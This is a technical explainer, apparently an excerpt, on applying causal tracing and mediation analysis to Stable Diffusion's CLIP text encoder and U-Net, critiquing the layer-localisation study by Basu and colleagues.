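# Causal Mediation Analysis of the CLIP Text Encoder and the U-Net in Stable Diffusion

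## Which parts of Stable Diffusion are compared, and what is causal mediation analysis?

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate pictures from text prompts. Its two main neural networks are a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), and a U-Net, which builds the picture using those vectors as a guide. Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In a neural network the intermediate steps are the internal layers, so the method can be used to find which layers carry a given piece of the input, such as an artist's name, through to the output.

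Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied causal mediation analysis to the CLIP text encoder and the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found many layers in the U-Net that could restore a lost attribute to the image, but only one in the text encoder.

### From the prompt to 77 vectors

*Interpretable Generative AI*, a set of slides by Basu on the same work, uses the prompt "Airplane in the style of Van Gogh" as a running example. A tokenizer lower-cases the text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It adds a start token before the text and an end token after it, then fills the sequence with padding tokens up to a fixed length of 77. If every word of the example is a single token, "airplane" is at position 2, "gogh" at position 8 and the end token at position 9, and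 padding fills the other 68 positions.

A lookup table then maps each token to a vector called its word embedding. At this point the embedding of "gogh" has no information about the rest of the sentence. Causal tracing, the form of mediation analysis that Basu and colleagues used, adds noise to the embeddings of the words under study before any layer has run.

The embeddings next pass through the text encoder proper. Stable Diffusion borrows it from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions and that has one encoder for each. The text half has 12 blocks. Every block contains a self-attention layer, in which tokens exchange information, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. Neither layer overwrites the token's vector. Each adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual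 Associations in GPT*, wrote the rule down for GPT language models, and the CLIP text encoder has the same GPT-style layout:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after block $l$, $a$ is what self-attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call the running sum $h$ the residual stream. The output of a single layer is only one term in this long sum, so replacing $a_i^{(l)}$ is a smaller change than replacing the whole of $h_i^{(l)}$, and the two experiments can lead to different conclusions about the same block.

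After block 12 there are 77 vectors, one per position, and they are all that the U-Net ever receives of the prompt.

### Causal attention

Self-attention in the text encoder runs in one direction. Weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, and the match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ determines how much of $j$'s value flows into $i$. A mask $M$ then removes every connection to a later token. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, give the formula:

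$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top + M}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

The softmax turns an entry of $-\infty$ into a weight of zero, so a token can read only itself and the tokens before it. This is called causal attention, where "causal" refers to the order of the tokens, not to causal inference. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, kept the mask for reasons unrelated to image generation. The mask made it possible to start from a pretrained language model or add language modelling as a side task, and the paper left both for future work.

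In the example, the vector for "airplane" therefore cannot contain information about Van Gogh, and the vector for "van" cannot reflect that "gogh" follows. Position 8 is the first whose vector can represent the full name, and every later position, including the end token and all 68 padding tokens, can hold a copy. Some encoders block attention to and from padding, but Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that CLIP's does not, so the padding vectors pick up content from the prompt.

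To test how much content the other vectors carry, Chen and colleagues took 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog" and masked the vectors of all five words, so that the U-Net could use only the start, end and padding vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 still drew at least one of the animals, or a blend of the two, in 96% of the images, compared with 98.5% without masking. The information must have come from the end and padding vectors, because the start token precedes every word and its vector is therefore the same for any prompt. Masking did make the images worse, and the share with both animals properly present fell from 12.25% to 3%. Yu and colleagues likewise found that word vectors matter more than padding vectors, and that padding vectors matter less the further they are from the words.

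### The U-Net

The U-Net is a denoiser with about 860 million parameters, compared with the text encoder's 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). During training, developers add random noise to images and the U-Net learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation this takes by running the process on a compressed representation of the image, the latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The text encoder needs to run only once per prompt, while the U-Net runs at every step, using the same 77 vectors from the text encoder each time.

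The U-Net is named for its U shape. Down-blocks shrink the latent to coarser and coarser grids, a mid-block works on the coarsest one, and up-blocks enlarge the grid again. Skip connections carry results from the down-blocks directly to the up-blocks at the same resolution, so information can bypass the mid-block.

Basu and colleagues divide the U-Net into 70 layers. Their list, which apparently mislabels one ResNet layer as self-attention, breaks down by name as follows.

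| Part | Self-attention | Cross-attention | Feedforward | ResNet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-blocks | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 26 |
| Mid-block | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Up-blocks | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 39 |
| Whole U-Net | 16 | 16 | 16 | 22 | 70 |

ResNet layers apply convolutions, which combine each position of the latent with its neighbours. In self-attention layers, distant positions of the image exchange information, with no causal mask. Feedforward layers do the job of the text encoder's MLPs, one position at a time. Cross-attention is where the prompt comes in. Rombach and colleagues define it with the usual attention formula, but take the queries from the image and the keys and values from the text:

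$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

In this formula, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's intermediate representation of the latent at step $t$, and $\tau(y)$ is the set of token vectors for prompt $y$. So a patch of sky in the half-finished airplane picture can draw heavily on the vector for "gogh" and barely on the one for "in".

The survey *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the U-Net receives two kinds of outside information, the step number through its ResNet blocks and the text through cross-attention. A layer other than cross-attention can get prompt information only indirectly, either from a cross-attention layer earlier in the same step or from the latent, which previous steps have already moved towards the prompt. For example, the first self-attention layer runs before any cross-attention layer, so its activation cannot depend on the prompt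 at the first step. At later steps it can, because the latent by then contains some of the Van Gogh style.

### Classifier-free guidance

One more piece of machinery sits between the U-Net's prediction and the picture. A denoiser that merely takes the prompt into account tends to follow it loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by replacing the condition with a null token at random during training. At generation time they ran both predictions and exaggerated the difference. In the notation of Basu and colleagues:

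$$\hat\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the prediction given the prompt vectors $c$, and the last is the prediction without them. With $\alpha = 0$ there is no guidance. Larger values make the image follow the prompt more closely, which Ho and Salimans found improves quality but reduces variety. In tracing, if an intervention shifts the prompted prediction by some amount and leaves the unprompted one unchanged, the guided prediction shifts by $1 + \alpha$ times that amount at every step.

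### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001, illustrates causal mediation analysis with a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Aspirin is a mediator because the drug affects whether patients take it, and it in turn affects their recovery.

Suppose that 40 of 100 patients recover without the drug and 70 recover with it. The total effect is 30 patients. Now give everyone the drug but hold each patient's aspirin at whatever he or she took before; if 60 recover, the direct effect is 20. For the indirect effect, withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin he or she would have taken while on it. If 50 recover, the indirect effect is 10. Write $x$ for treatment, $x^*$ for no treatment, $Y$ for recovery and $Z_x$ for the aspirin a patient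 would take under $x$, and Pearl's definitions are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Total effect} &= E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}] \\
\text{Direct effect} &= E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}] \\
\text{Indirect effect} &= E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]
\end{aligned}$$

In these made-up figures, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that this is always true in linear systems, but not necessarily in others. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The patient recovers under treatment, but the direct effect is zero because the drug doesn't work when aspirin is held at its untreated level of none. The indirect effect is also zero if aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. If instead either the drug or aspirin is enough by itself, the direct and indirect effects are each as large as the total.

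Because neural networks are nonlinear, a layer with no measurable indirect effect may still be indispensable, and several layers may each appear to account for the entire effect. Counts of the layers that "store" something can therefore be misleading.

Nobody can observe the same patient both on and off a drug, but an experimenter can run a neural network on the same input repeatedly and set any internal value by hand. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in GPT-2, a language model. They treated individual neurons and attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) as mediators. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and that change is the total effect. To measure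 a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it had taken for "man". Much of the effect passed through few components. In the smallest standard GPT-2, on one set of test sentences, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

### Where language models recall facts

Meng and colleagues turned this into the procedure that Basu and colleagues later adapted. They wanted to find where a GPT model recalls a fact, such as that "The Space Needle is in downtown" should continue with "Seattle". They first ran the model on the intact prompt and saved every activation. They then ran it with noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually kept the model from answering correctly. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with a single saved activation copied back in and measured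 how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. In Pearl's terms, the noisy prompt is $x^*$, the intact prompt is $x$, and the recovery is the indirect effect of the copied activation.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average. When Meng and colleagues measured the two layer types separately, the MLPs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers had no effect when they froze the MLPs in their corrupted state, but freezing attention did not have a comparable result. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject once the model has processed its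 whole name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

Basu and colleagues had this picture in mind when they called their single early self-attention layer a stark contrast with language models. The contrast is real but somewhat less sharp than that, partly because the two studies restored different numbers of layers. The figures of 6.6 and 1.6 come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, whereas Basu and colleagues restored one layer at a time. When Meng and colleagues restored single MLP and attention outputs, they found generally negligible effects.

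Early attention also played a role in some language models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 28 and 44 layers, Meng and colleagues saw a more noticeable effect from the first attention layers at the last subject token. They suggested that a shallower model has to gather up the subject's name within a layer or two. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up, found the same strong early effect in GPT-J and interpreted it similarly, as the model recognising a name that spans several tokens. A further test in that paper indicated that attention was not an important mediator of the fact itself. CLIP's text encoder, with 12 blocks, is shallower than any of these models.

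## How does causal tracing work on an image generator?

Meng and colleagues could measure the effect of each intervention directly from the probability the language model assigned to one word. Stable Diffusion outputs an image instead, and it runs its U-Net many times to produce that image. To adapt causal tracing to it, Basu and colleagues had to decide which denoising steps to copy an activation into and how to score the finished image as a number.

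The U-Net and the text encoder are traced separately. Each trace follows Meng and colleagues in comparing a clean run, a corrupted run with Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) added to the subject's word embeddings, and a restored run.

### The trace in the U-Net

For a caption such as "airplane in the style of van gogh", the procedure is:

1. Draw random starting noise $z_T$ for the latent. Encode the intact caption, generate a picture from $z_T$, and save the output of every U-Net layer at every denoising step.
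2. Add Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "van" and "gogh". Encode the noisy sequence and generate a second picture from the same $z_T$.
3. Pick one layer $a_i$ and repeat step 2, but at every denoising step replace the output of $a_i$ with the output saved for that step in the clean run.
4. Score the restored picture against the original caption, then return to step 3 with the next layer.

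With the denoising step written out as $t$, the replacement in step 3 is

$$a_i^{\text{corr}}(t) \leftarrow a_i^{\text{clean}}(t) \qquad \text{for every } t = T, \dots, 1$$

Noise added to two words changes 71 of the 77 vectors that the text encoder outputs. The first six stay the same because causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The U-Net still receives a clean vector for "airplane", so a corrupted run can produce a good airplane without the Van Gogh style.

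If $a_i$ sits early in the U-Net, later cross-attention layers still receive the 71 corrupted vectors and can undo some of the effect of restoring it. But the layer is restored at every step, and the latent carries each step's result into the next. The final picture therefore reflects the layer's accumulated influence, and the trace cannot distinguish a layer that matters in the first few steps from one that matters in the last few. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, faced the same problem with language models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. They traced a single pass through the network, because restoring a layer over many steps would have mixed the contributions of those steps.

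The method also takes a lot of computation. Each caption needs a clean picture, a corrupted picture and 70 restored ones. At one picture per run, the 1,344 captions that Basu and colleagues built for their four main attributes would require almost 97,000 pictures for the U-Net alone.

### The trace in the text encoder

Here the intervention is over before the first denoising step:

1. Run the text encoder on the intact caption. Save the output of all 24 layers (12 self-attention layers and 12 MLPs) at every token.
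2. Add noise to the subject's word embeddings, run the encoder, and generate the corrupted picture from the resulting vectors.
3. Run the encoder on the same noisy embeddings again. At one layer $a_i$ and one token $j$, replace the output with the saved clean vector, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Generate a picture from the resulting vectors, $c'$, with an unmodified U-Net. Score it against the original caption, then return to step 3 with another layer or token.

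This trace copies a single vector once, where the U-Net trace copies a layer's whole output at every step.

The copied vector replaces only one term in the residual stream. If that term is the output of the first self-attention layer at "gogh", the noisy embedding of "gogh" is still in the sum, and the next MLP takes that sum as input. If the style returns, the later layers can use the clean term despite the noisy embedding.

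Basu's slides show the encoder trace for "Photo of a bottle in a room", with the same layer restored at the first, second and third tokens, at "bottle", and at "room". Restoring the first three tokens cannot change the result. They come before "bottle", so causal attention keeps the noise from reaching them, and the clean vector copied in is identical to the one it replaces. Only restoring "bottle" or a later token tests where the information is.

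### Settings that the paper leaves open

Basu and colleagues do not report the noise scale, the random seeds, the number of denoising steps or the guidance weight. They released code with the paper, and anyone repeating the experiment will have to take these settings from the code or choose new ones.

Too little noise leaves some of the Van Gogh style in the corrupted picture, so there is less to restore and every layer appears to do well, while a lot of noise gives the network vectors unlike any it was trained on. For each model, Park and Jo measured the standard deviation of the subject tokens' embeddings and set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that value.

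Stable Diffusion draws a different picture for each seed. The seed controls the starting noise and, in samplers that add fresh noise along the way, the noise at intermediate steps (Xu, Zhang and Shi, 2024, *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*). Basu and colleagues used the DDIM sampler, which in its usual form adds no fresh noise, so their runs would only have needed to share the starting noise. The procedures above assume that they did. Otherwise the airplane would sit in a different place in each picture, and the U-Net trace would copy activations for one layout into another. The corrupted and restored runs should also use the same random noise on the embeddings, or part of the measured effect will come from the difference in noise.

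After the first step, the clean and corrupted runs have different latents. "The clean activation at step 20" could then mean the layer's output during the clean run, or the output it would give for the clean prompt and the corrupted run's current latent. The formula in the paper fits either reading. Basu's slides show the activations being stored during the clean run, which suggests the first reading. If so, a copied U-Net activation can include information about the half-finished clean picture as well as the prompt.

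A further ambiguity comes from classifier-free guidance, which needs one prediction with the prompt and one without it at every step. The layer $a_i$ has an activation in both passes. In the formula for the U-Net trace, Basu and colleagues mark both predictions as restored. In the formula for the text encoder they change only the prompted one, as they must, since the other doesn't use the caption. Suppose a restoration shifts the prompted prediction by $\delta_c$ and the unprompted one by $\delta_u$. The guided prediction then shifts by

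$$(1+\alpha)\,\delta_c - \alpha\,\delta_u$$

For $\alpha = 6.5$, a shift of $\delta$ in both the prompted and unprompted predictions changes the result by $\delta$, while the same shift in the prompted prediction alone changes it by $7.5\delta$. A layer could therefore pass the test under one implementation and fail it under the other. The formula also doesn't specify whether the unprompted pass gets its own saved activation or a copy of the prompted one.

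Newer software makes omissions like these easier to avoid. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit for intervening on image generators. The toolkit logs the model version, seeds, intervention sites and schedule of every run.

### The probe captions

Basu and colleagues built their captions by filling in templates:

| Attribute | Template | Combinations | Captions |
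|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A photo of *object* in *location* | 24 objects × 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | A *object* in the style of *artist* | 80 objects × 7 styles | 560 |
| Color | A *color* *object* | 80 objects × 7 colors | 560 |
| Action | An *animal* *action* | 14 animals × 4 actions | 56 |

The objects come from MS-COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. The seven styles are those of six artists, plus "baroque". For the action captions, Basu and colleagues asked ChatGPT which animals can eat, run, sit and sprint.

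"Tv" appears twice in the list of 24 objects, so the set has 161 distinct object captions, not 168. The actions are also less varied than they appear, because running and sprinting would be hard to tell apart in a still picture. Some of Basu and colleagues' printed examples, such as "a photo of a car in a desert" and "a cat standing", use words that are not in their lists. These problems are unlikely to change the broad results, but the action attribute in particular rests on few captions.

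They also wrote 96 captions for viewpoint ("A *object* from the *viewpoint*") and 96 for count ("A photo of *count* objects in a room"), but set these attributes aside because the unmodified model often gets them wrong. They show one illustrative trace for viewpoint and none for count. Tracing only works when the clean run draws the attribute correctly. If the clean image for "6 laptops" has only four, restoring activations from that run can't add the missing two.

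The same concern applies, less strongly, to the four attributes Basu and colleagues kept. Combining terms mechanically produces prompts for things like a blue banana or an oven on a beach, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not depict all of them correctly. Park and Jo dealt with this by tracing only facts the clean model already answered correctly. Basu and colleagues describe no such filter for individual captions.

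### The average indirect effect

To score a picture, Basu and colleagues used the CLIP-Score. A CLIP model turns the picture and the caption into one vector each, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two, which is higher the more closely the vectors point in the same direction. For a set of $N$ captions $c$, the average indirect effect (AIE) of a layer is then

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\Big[\mathrm{CLIPScore}\big(x^{\text{restored}}(a_i),\, c\big) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}\big(x^{\text{corr}},\, c\big)\Big]$$

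where $x^{\text{restored}}(a_i)$ is the picture with layer $a_i$ restored and $x^{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted picture. The preprint put the difference inside absolute value signs, so that a restoration that made the picture worse would have counted as a positive effect. Basu and colleagues removed the signs in the published version.

They also left out the corrupted picture's score, because it is the same whichever layer they restore, and reported only the restored score. The invented numbers below show what this simplification keeps and loses.

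| Caption (invented scores) | Clean | Corrupted | Layer A restored | Layer B restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane in the style of Van Gogh | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Bicycle in the style of Monet | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.315 | 0.235 | 0.270 | 0.265 |

Layer A has a restored score of 0.270, and layer B has 0.265. Subtracting the corrupted average of 0.235 from both gives indirect effects of 0.035 and 0.030, so A still leads by 0.005. Subtracting this average doesn't change the order of the layers as long as they are all tested on the same captions and corrupted pictures, because the average is then the same for every layer.

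But layer A scores 0.27 on both captions. On the airplane, that is a gain of 0.06 out of the 0.10 that the noise took away. On the bicycle, it is a gain of only 0.01 out of 0.06. So we can't tell from the restored score whether a layer brought the style back or had little to repair in the first place.

Park and Jo used a normalized effect that measures the share recovered. They worked with the probability of the correct word, and with CLIP-Scores in its place the formula for one caption would be

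$$100 \times \frac{\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{restored}}) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corr}})}{\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{clean}}) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corr}})}$$

0% means no recovery and 100% means full recovery. Layer A recovers 60% on the airplane and 17% on the bicycle, an average of 38%. Layer B recovers 20% and 67%, an average of 43%. B is now ahead of A because this average counts every caption equally, however little the noise damaged its picture.

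Park and Jo normalized because noise opens a much wider gap between clean and corrupted scores in some models than in others, which makes absolute gains hard to compare. But when that gap is tiny, a small fluctuation in the restored score becomes a huge percentage. For this reason, in one comparison they excluded facts to which the clean model gave a probability below 0.1. CLIP-Scores would be prone to the same problem. Dividing the average gain by the average loss might be safer, and gives 44% for layer A and 38% for layer B. By the same calculation, the strongest single restoration that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL recovered 47% of the loss (8.7 of 18.6 points). Calculating this share requires the clean and corrupted averages for the same captions as well as the restored scores.

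### From a score to a label

Basu and colleagues used human judgments to set a cut-off that turns the continuous CLIP-Score into a yes-or-no label for whether a layer is a causal state. For each attribute, they took 10 prompts, restored the layers one at a time, and had people mark in a notebook interface whether each picture was faithful to its caption. They kept the layers marked as causal for all 10 prompts and computed each layer's average CLIP-Score over those prompts. The lowest average became the cut-off for that attribute, which they then applied to the full set of probe captions. They do not say how many people rated the pictures or how often the raters agreed.

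Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three layers pass the human test for style, with average scores of 0.29, 0.28 and 0.26. The cut-off is then 0.26, the lowest of the three. On the 560 style captions, a layer that averages 0.262 counts as causal and one that averages 0.259 does not, though nobody could see a difference of 0.003 in the pictures.

This matters because, as Basu and colleagues observe, the scores of faithful and unfaithful pictures differ only slightly, which is why they wanted a calibrated threshold. An ordinary photograph of an airplane already matches much of "airplane in the style of van gogh", so losing the style lowers the score only partly.

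CLIP-Scores differ a good deal between captions, even without any intervention. When Prakash and colleagues demonstrated their toolkit on a newer model, SDXL-Turbo, they measured 0.32 for "A photo of Jack Sparrow" and 0.27 for "A photo of Simba". A fixed cut-off of 0.29 would fail the Simba picture even though nothing had gone wrong with it.

Averaging over many captions helps with this, but the cut-off comes from only 10. If the scores for one layer have a standard deviation of 0.03 across captions (an invented but plausible figure), the standard error is about 0.001 for an average over 560 captions and about 0.01 for an average over 10. The cut-off may therefore be much less precise than the layers' scores on the probe set. If the 10 captions happen to be hard, the cut-off will be too low and extra layers will pass.

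Using the lowest average as the cut-off also adds a bias. The lowest average tends to fall as people agree on more layers, so an attribute with many agreed causal states tends to get a more lenient cut-off and gain still more causal states. Requiring success on all 10 prompts works against this bias by keeping weak layers out of the calculation.

The cut-off strongly affects how many layers count as causal, but not how the layers rank by score. With a different cut-off, many U-Net layers would probably still count as restoring an attribute, though the exact number might change. For the text encoder, the claim of a single causal state is only as strong as the gap in score between the top two layers.

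### Noise or a different prompt

Vig and colleagues corrupted the input by replacing the word "nurse" with "man" rather than by adding noise. For the airplane, the equivalent would be to generate the corrupted picture from a caption that names another artist.

The two corruptions test for different information. Noise is meant to destroy everything the encoder could get from the name, including that it belongs to a painter and that the painter is Van Gogh. Swapping in another painter's name keeps most of this information the same in both runs, so the trace can detect only layers that carry the difference between the two artists. A layer that carries only the information that the image should be a painting would show an effect with noise but not with the swap.

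A noisy embedding also matches no entry in the vocabulary, so the text encoder was not trained on such vectors. The noise affects the encoder's output at every later position, so the U-Net may receive 71 vectors unlike those it was trained on. Its behaviour may then reveal little about how it handles ordinary prompts. Swapping a name instead keeps both runs within the kind of input the model was trained on.

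In language models, the choice of corruption can change which components causal tracing identifies. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* when they compared Gaussian noise with swapped names. On factual recall, noise produced a more pronounced peak in the MLP layers than swapping did. They suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by pushing it outside its training distribution, and recommended swapping where possible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, likewise advised choosing a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one only in the feature under study. Practice is still mixed, and Park and Jo used noise in 2026.

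Swapping the name also has drawbacks. The two captions should have the same number of tokens, or the positions after the name will no longer line up. If each word is one token, "van gogh" has two, so "monet" would be a poor replacement. The results also depend on which name the experimenter picks. But a swap would allow a sharper score, because the experimenter could subtract the picture's similarity to the other artist's caption from its similarity to the Van Gogh caption. Much of what the two captions share, such as the airplane, would cancel out, and so would some of the effect of the picture's overall quality.

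Basu and colleagues used noise for both traces and did not repeat them with swapped captions, so it is unknown how much the pattern of causal states in Stable Diffusion 1.4 depends on the kind of corruption.

### Enough, but not necessarily needed

Restoration repairs one activation in a damaged run. If the Van Gogh style returns, that activation was sufficient to bring it back, given everything the noise had left intact. To test whether the activation is necessary, one damages it in a clean run and sees whether the style disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first experiment denoising and the second noising (neither term refers to the denoising steps of a diffusion model).

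The results can differ, depending on how the layers work together. Consider two layers, A and B, in three simple arrangements:

| Arrangement | Repair either layer in a corrupted run | Damage either layer in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough by itself | Style returns | Style survives |
| The model needs both layers together | Style stays lost | Style disappears |
| A passes the style on to B, with no other route | Style returns | Style disappears |

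Tracing gives the same result whether the network holds two independent copies of the style or passes a single piece of information through two stages. A long list of causal states is therefore not enough by itself to show that the model stores an attribute in many places.

In the second arrangement, as with Pearl's patient who needs the drug and aspirin together, tracing finds nothing. So "non-causal" in the results of Basu and colleagues does not mean "irrelevant". *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) similarly criticizes causal tracing of image generators for locating layers that store knowledge without showing how the other layers contribute to the concept.

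Sufficiency can also be trivial. Copying the U-Net's final noise predictions from the clean run at every step, with the same starting noise, would reproduce the clean picture exactly. The copied predictions would be sufficient for the Van Gogh style and everything else in the picture, but this would not show that the style was stored there.

The two kinds of test sometimes agree. Park and Jo followed up their traces by zeroing the MLP outputs at the last subject token, in windows of 10 layers, and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer fell. The windows where zeroing lowered it most were largely those where restoration had raised it most, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 in the two diffusion language models they checked. The U-Net may not behave the same way, because it has skip connections and makes many repeated passes.

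Basu and colleagues did not run the reverse experiment as part of their tracing, although their edits of individual text-encoder layers come closer to it. A follow-up by Basu and others, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), starts from a clean run and gives a different prompt to a few of the U-Net's cross-attention layers while the rest still receive the original. If the style then disappears from the picture, it depends on those few layers receiving the original prompt, even when all the other layers do.

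## What does tracing find in the U-Net?

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, many U-Net layers can each restore a lost attribute on their own, and these layers vary by attribute. Basu and colleagues found causal states in the down-blocks, the mid-block and the up-blocks, most densely in the up-blocks. They contrasted this with language models, where Meng and colleagues had traced facts to a few neighbouring layers.

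### The map over 70 layers

Basu and colleagues show the result for each attribute as a row of bars shaded by the CLIP-Score of the restored pictures. They do not state how many of the 70 layers count as causal. The up-blocks contain 39 of the layers, so more than half of the causal states would be there even if they were scattered at random.

A layer near the end of the U-Net may also pass the test more easily because fewer layers after it receive the corrupted prompt. In the Diffusers library, whose layer names Basu and colleagues use, only one attention block and the output layers come after the last ResNet layer. Copying that layer's output at every step is therefore close to copying the U-Net's final noise prediction, which would reproduce the clean picture regardless of what the layer does.

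For each attribute, they show pictures from one layer that restored it and one that did not:

| Attribute | Restored the attribute | Did not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Second ResNet layer of the second down-block | First cross-attention layer of the first down-block |
| Style | First self-attention layer of the first down-block | Second cross-attention layer of the third down-block |
| Color | First feedforward layer of the second down-block | Feedforward layer of the mid-block |
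| Action | Cross-attention layer of the mid-block | Second cross-attention layer of the third down-block |

None of the examples comes from the up-blocks, where the causal states are densest. Several are also tendencies with exceptions. For instance, the first self-attention layer restored the style in most cases, and the non-causal layer for action failed on most prompts, especially those about sprinting, running or eating.

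The causal layers differ by attribute. For example, the first self-attention layer is causal for style but not for objects, color or action, while the mid-block cross-attention layer is causal for action but not for objects, color or style. Each attribute has its own cut-off, though, so a layer that scores near the cut-offs could count as causal for one attribute and not for another even if its effects on the two are similar.

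Studies using other methods have also found this kind of variation. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) found that the importance of components in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a transformer instead of a U-Net, varies substantially with the attribute. The best place to intervene may even depend on the prompt. When Prakash and colleagues altered cross-attention activations in SDXL-Turbo to add glasses, intervening on the down-blocks worked for a picture of Simba, but intervening on the up-blocks worked best for Jack Sparrow.

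### What the first self-attention layer can carry

At each step, the first self-attention layer runs before any text enters the U-Net, so any information it carries about Van Gogh must come from the latent.

Restoring the first self-attention layer brought the style back, so the activations the trace copies must come from the clean run. If the trace instead copied the layer's output for the clean prompt and the corrupted run's current latent, restoring this layer would do nothing, because the layer receives no text and its latent would be the same as in the corrupted run.

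The restored layer therefore brings in features of a half-finished Van Gogh picture. The layer works on the finest grid in the U-Net, where brushwork would be visible, and this may be why it restores style but not objects or actions. This explanation is a guess based on the architecture, as Basu and colleagues do not offer one.

### Restoring a ResNet layer is a bigger intervention

The layers in the map differ in how much their outputs contain. In Diffusers, an attention or feedforward layer outputs only what it adds to the running representation of the image. A ResNet layer outputs its input plus its own contribution, which is the whole running representation at that point. If Basu and colleagues copied the outputs of the layers they name, restoring a ResNet layer also restored everything that earlier layers had added to this representation, leaving corrupted information only in the skip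 connections from those earlier layers.

This gives ResNet layers an advantage unrelated to what their weights store, which is a reason for caution about the conclusion that the ResNet blocks store a significant amount of knowledge. The advantage cannot explain the whole map, because a self-attention layer restored style and a feedforward layer restored color.

### Replacing the whole caption with noise

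Ordinary tracing does not corrupt the vectors before the subject, such as those for "a photo of an" in "a photo of an apple in a room". In an appendix, Basu and colleagues describe a harsher test, in which they restored one layer and replaced the entire text embedding with Gaussian noise in every later cross-attention layer.

They restored the second ResNet layer of the second down-block, the same layer as in the table. In the Diffusers layer order, 13 of the 16 cross-attention layers come after it. None of those 13 received usable text, yet restoring the layer brought back the objects named in the captions, whereas restoring randomly chosen non-causal layers did not. Basu and colleagues concluded that the U-Net can bypass the prompt completely if certain causal states are active, and they described the activations of such layers as signatures of visual attributes.

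The evidence for this is a set of example images covering one causal layer and one attribute. Basu and colleagues give no success rate or average CLIP-Score for the test, so the examples show that the bypass can happen but not how often.

They also do not specify which caption the three earlier cross-attention layers received. If it was the clean caption, those layers could have passed some information about the apple to the up-blocks through skip connections. The failures with other layers make it less likely that this information was enough by itself, but choosing a different layer also changes how many cross-attention layers come before it.

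Even a reliable bypass would not show that the ResNet layer's weights store what an apple looks like, because halfway through generation the copied activation already encodes a half-finished picture with an apple in it. Restoring the layer only during the first few steps would better test whether it carries the concept of an apple or the picture of one.

### Text enters only through cross-attention

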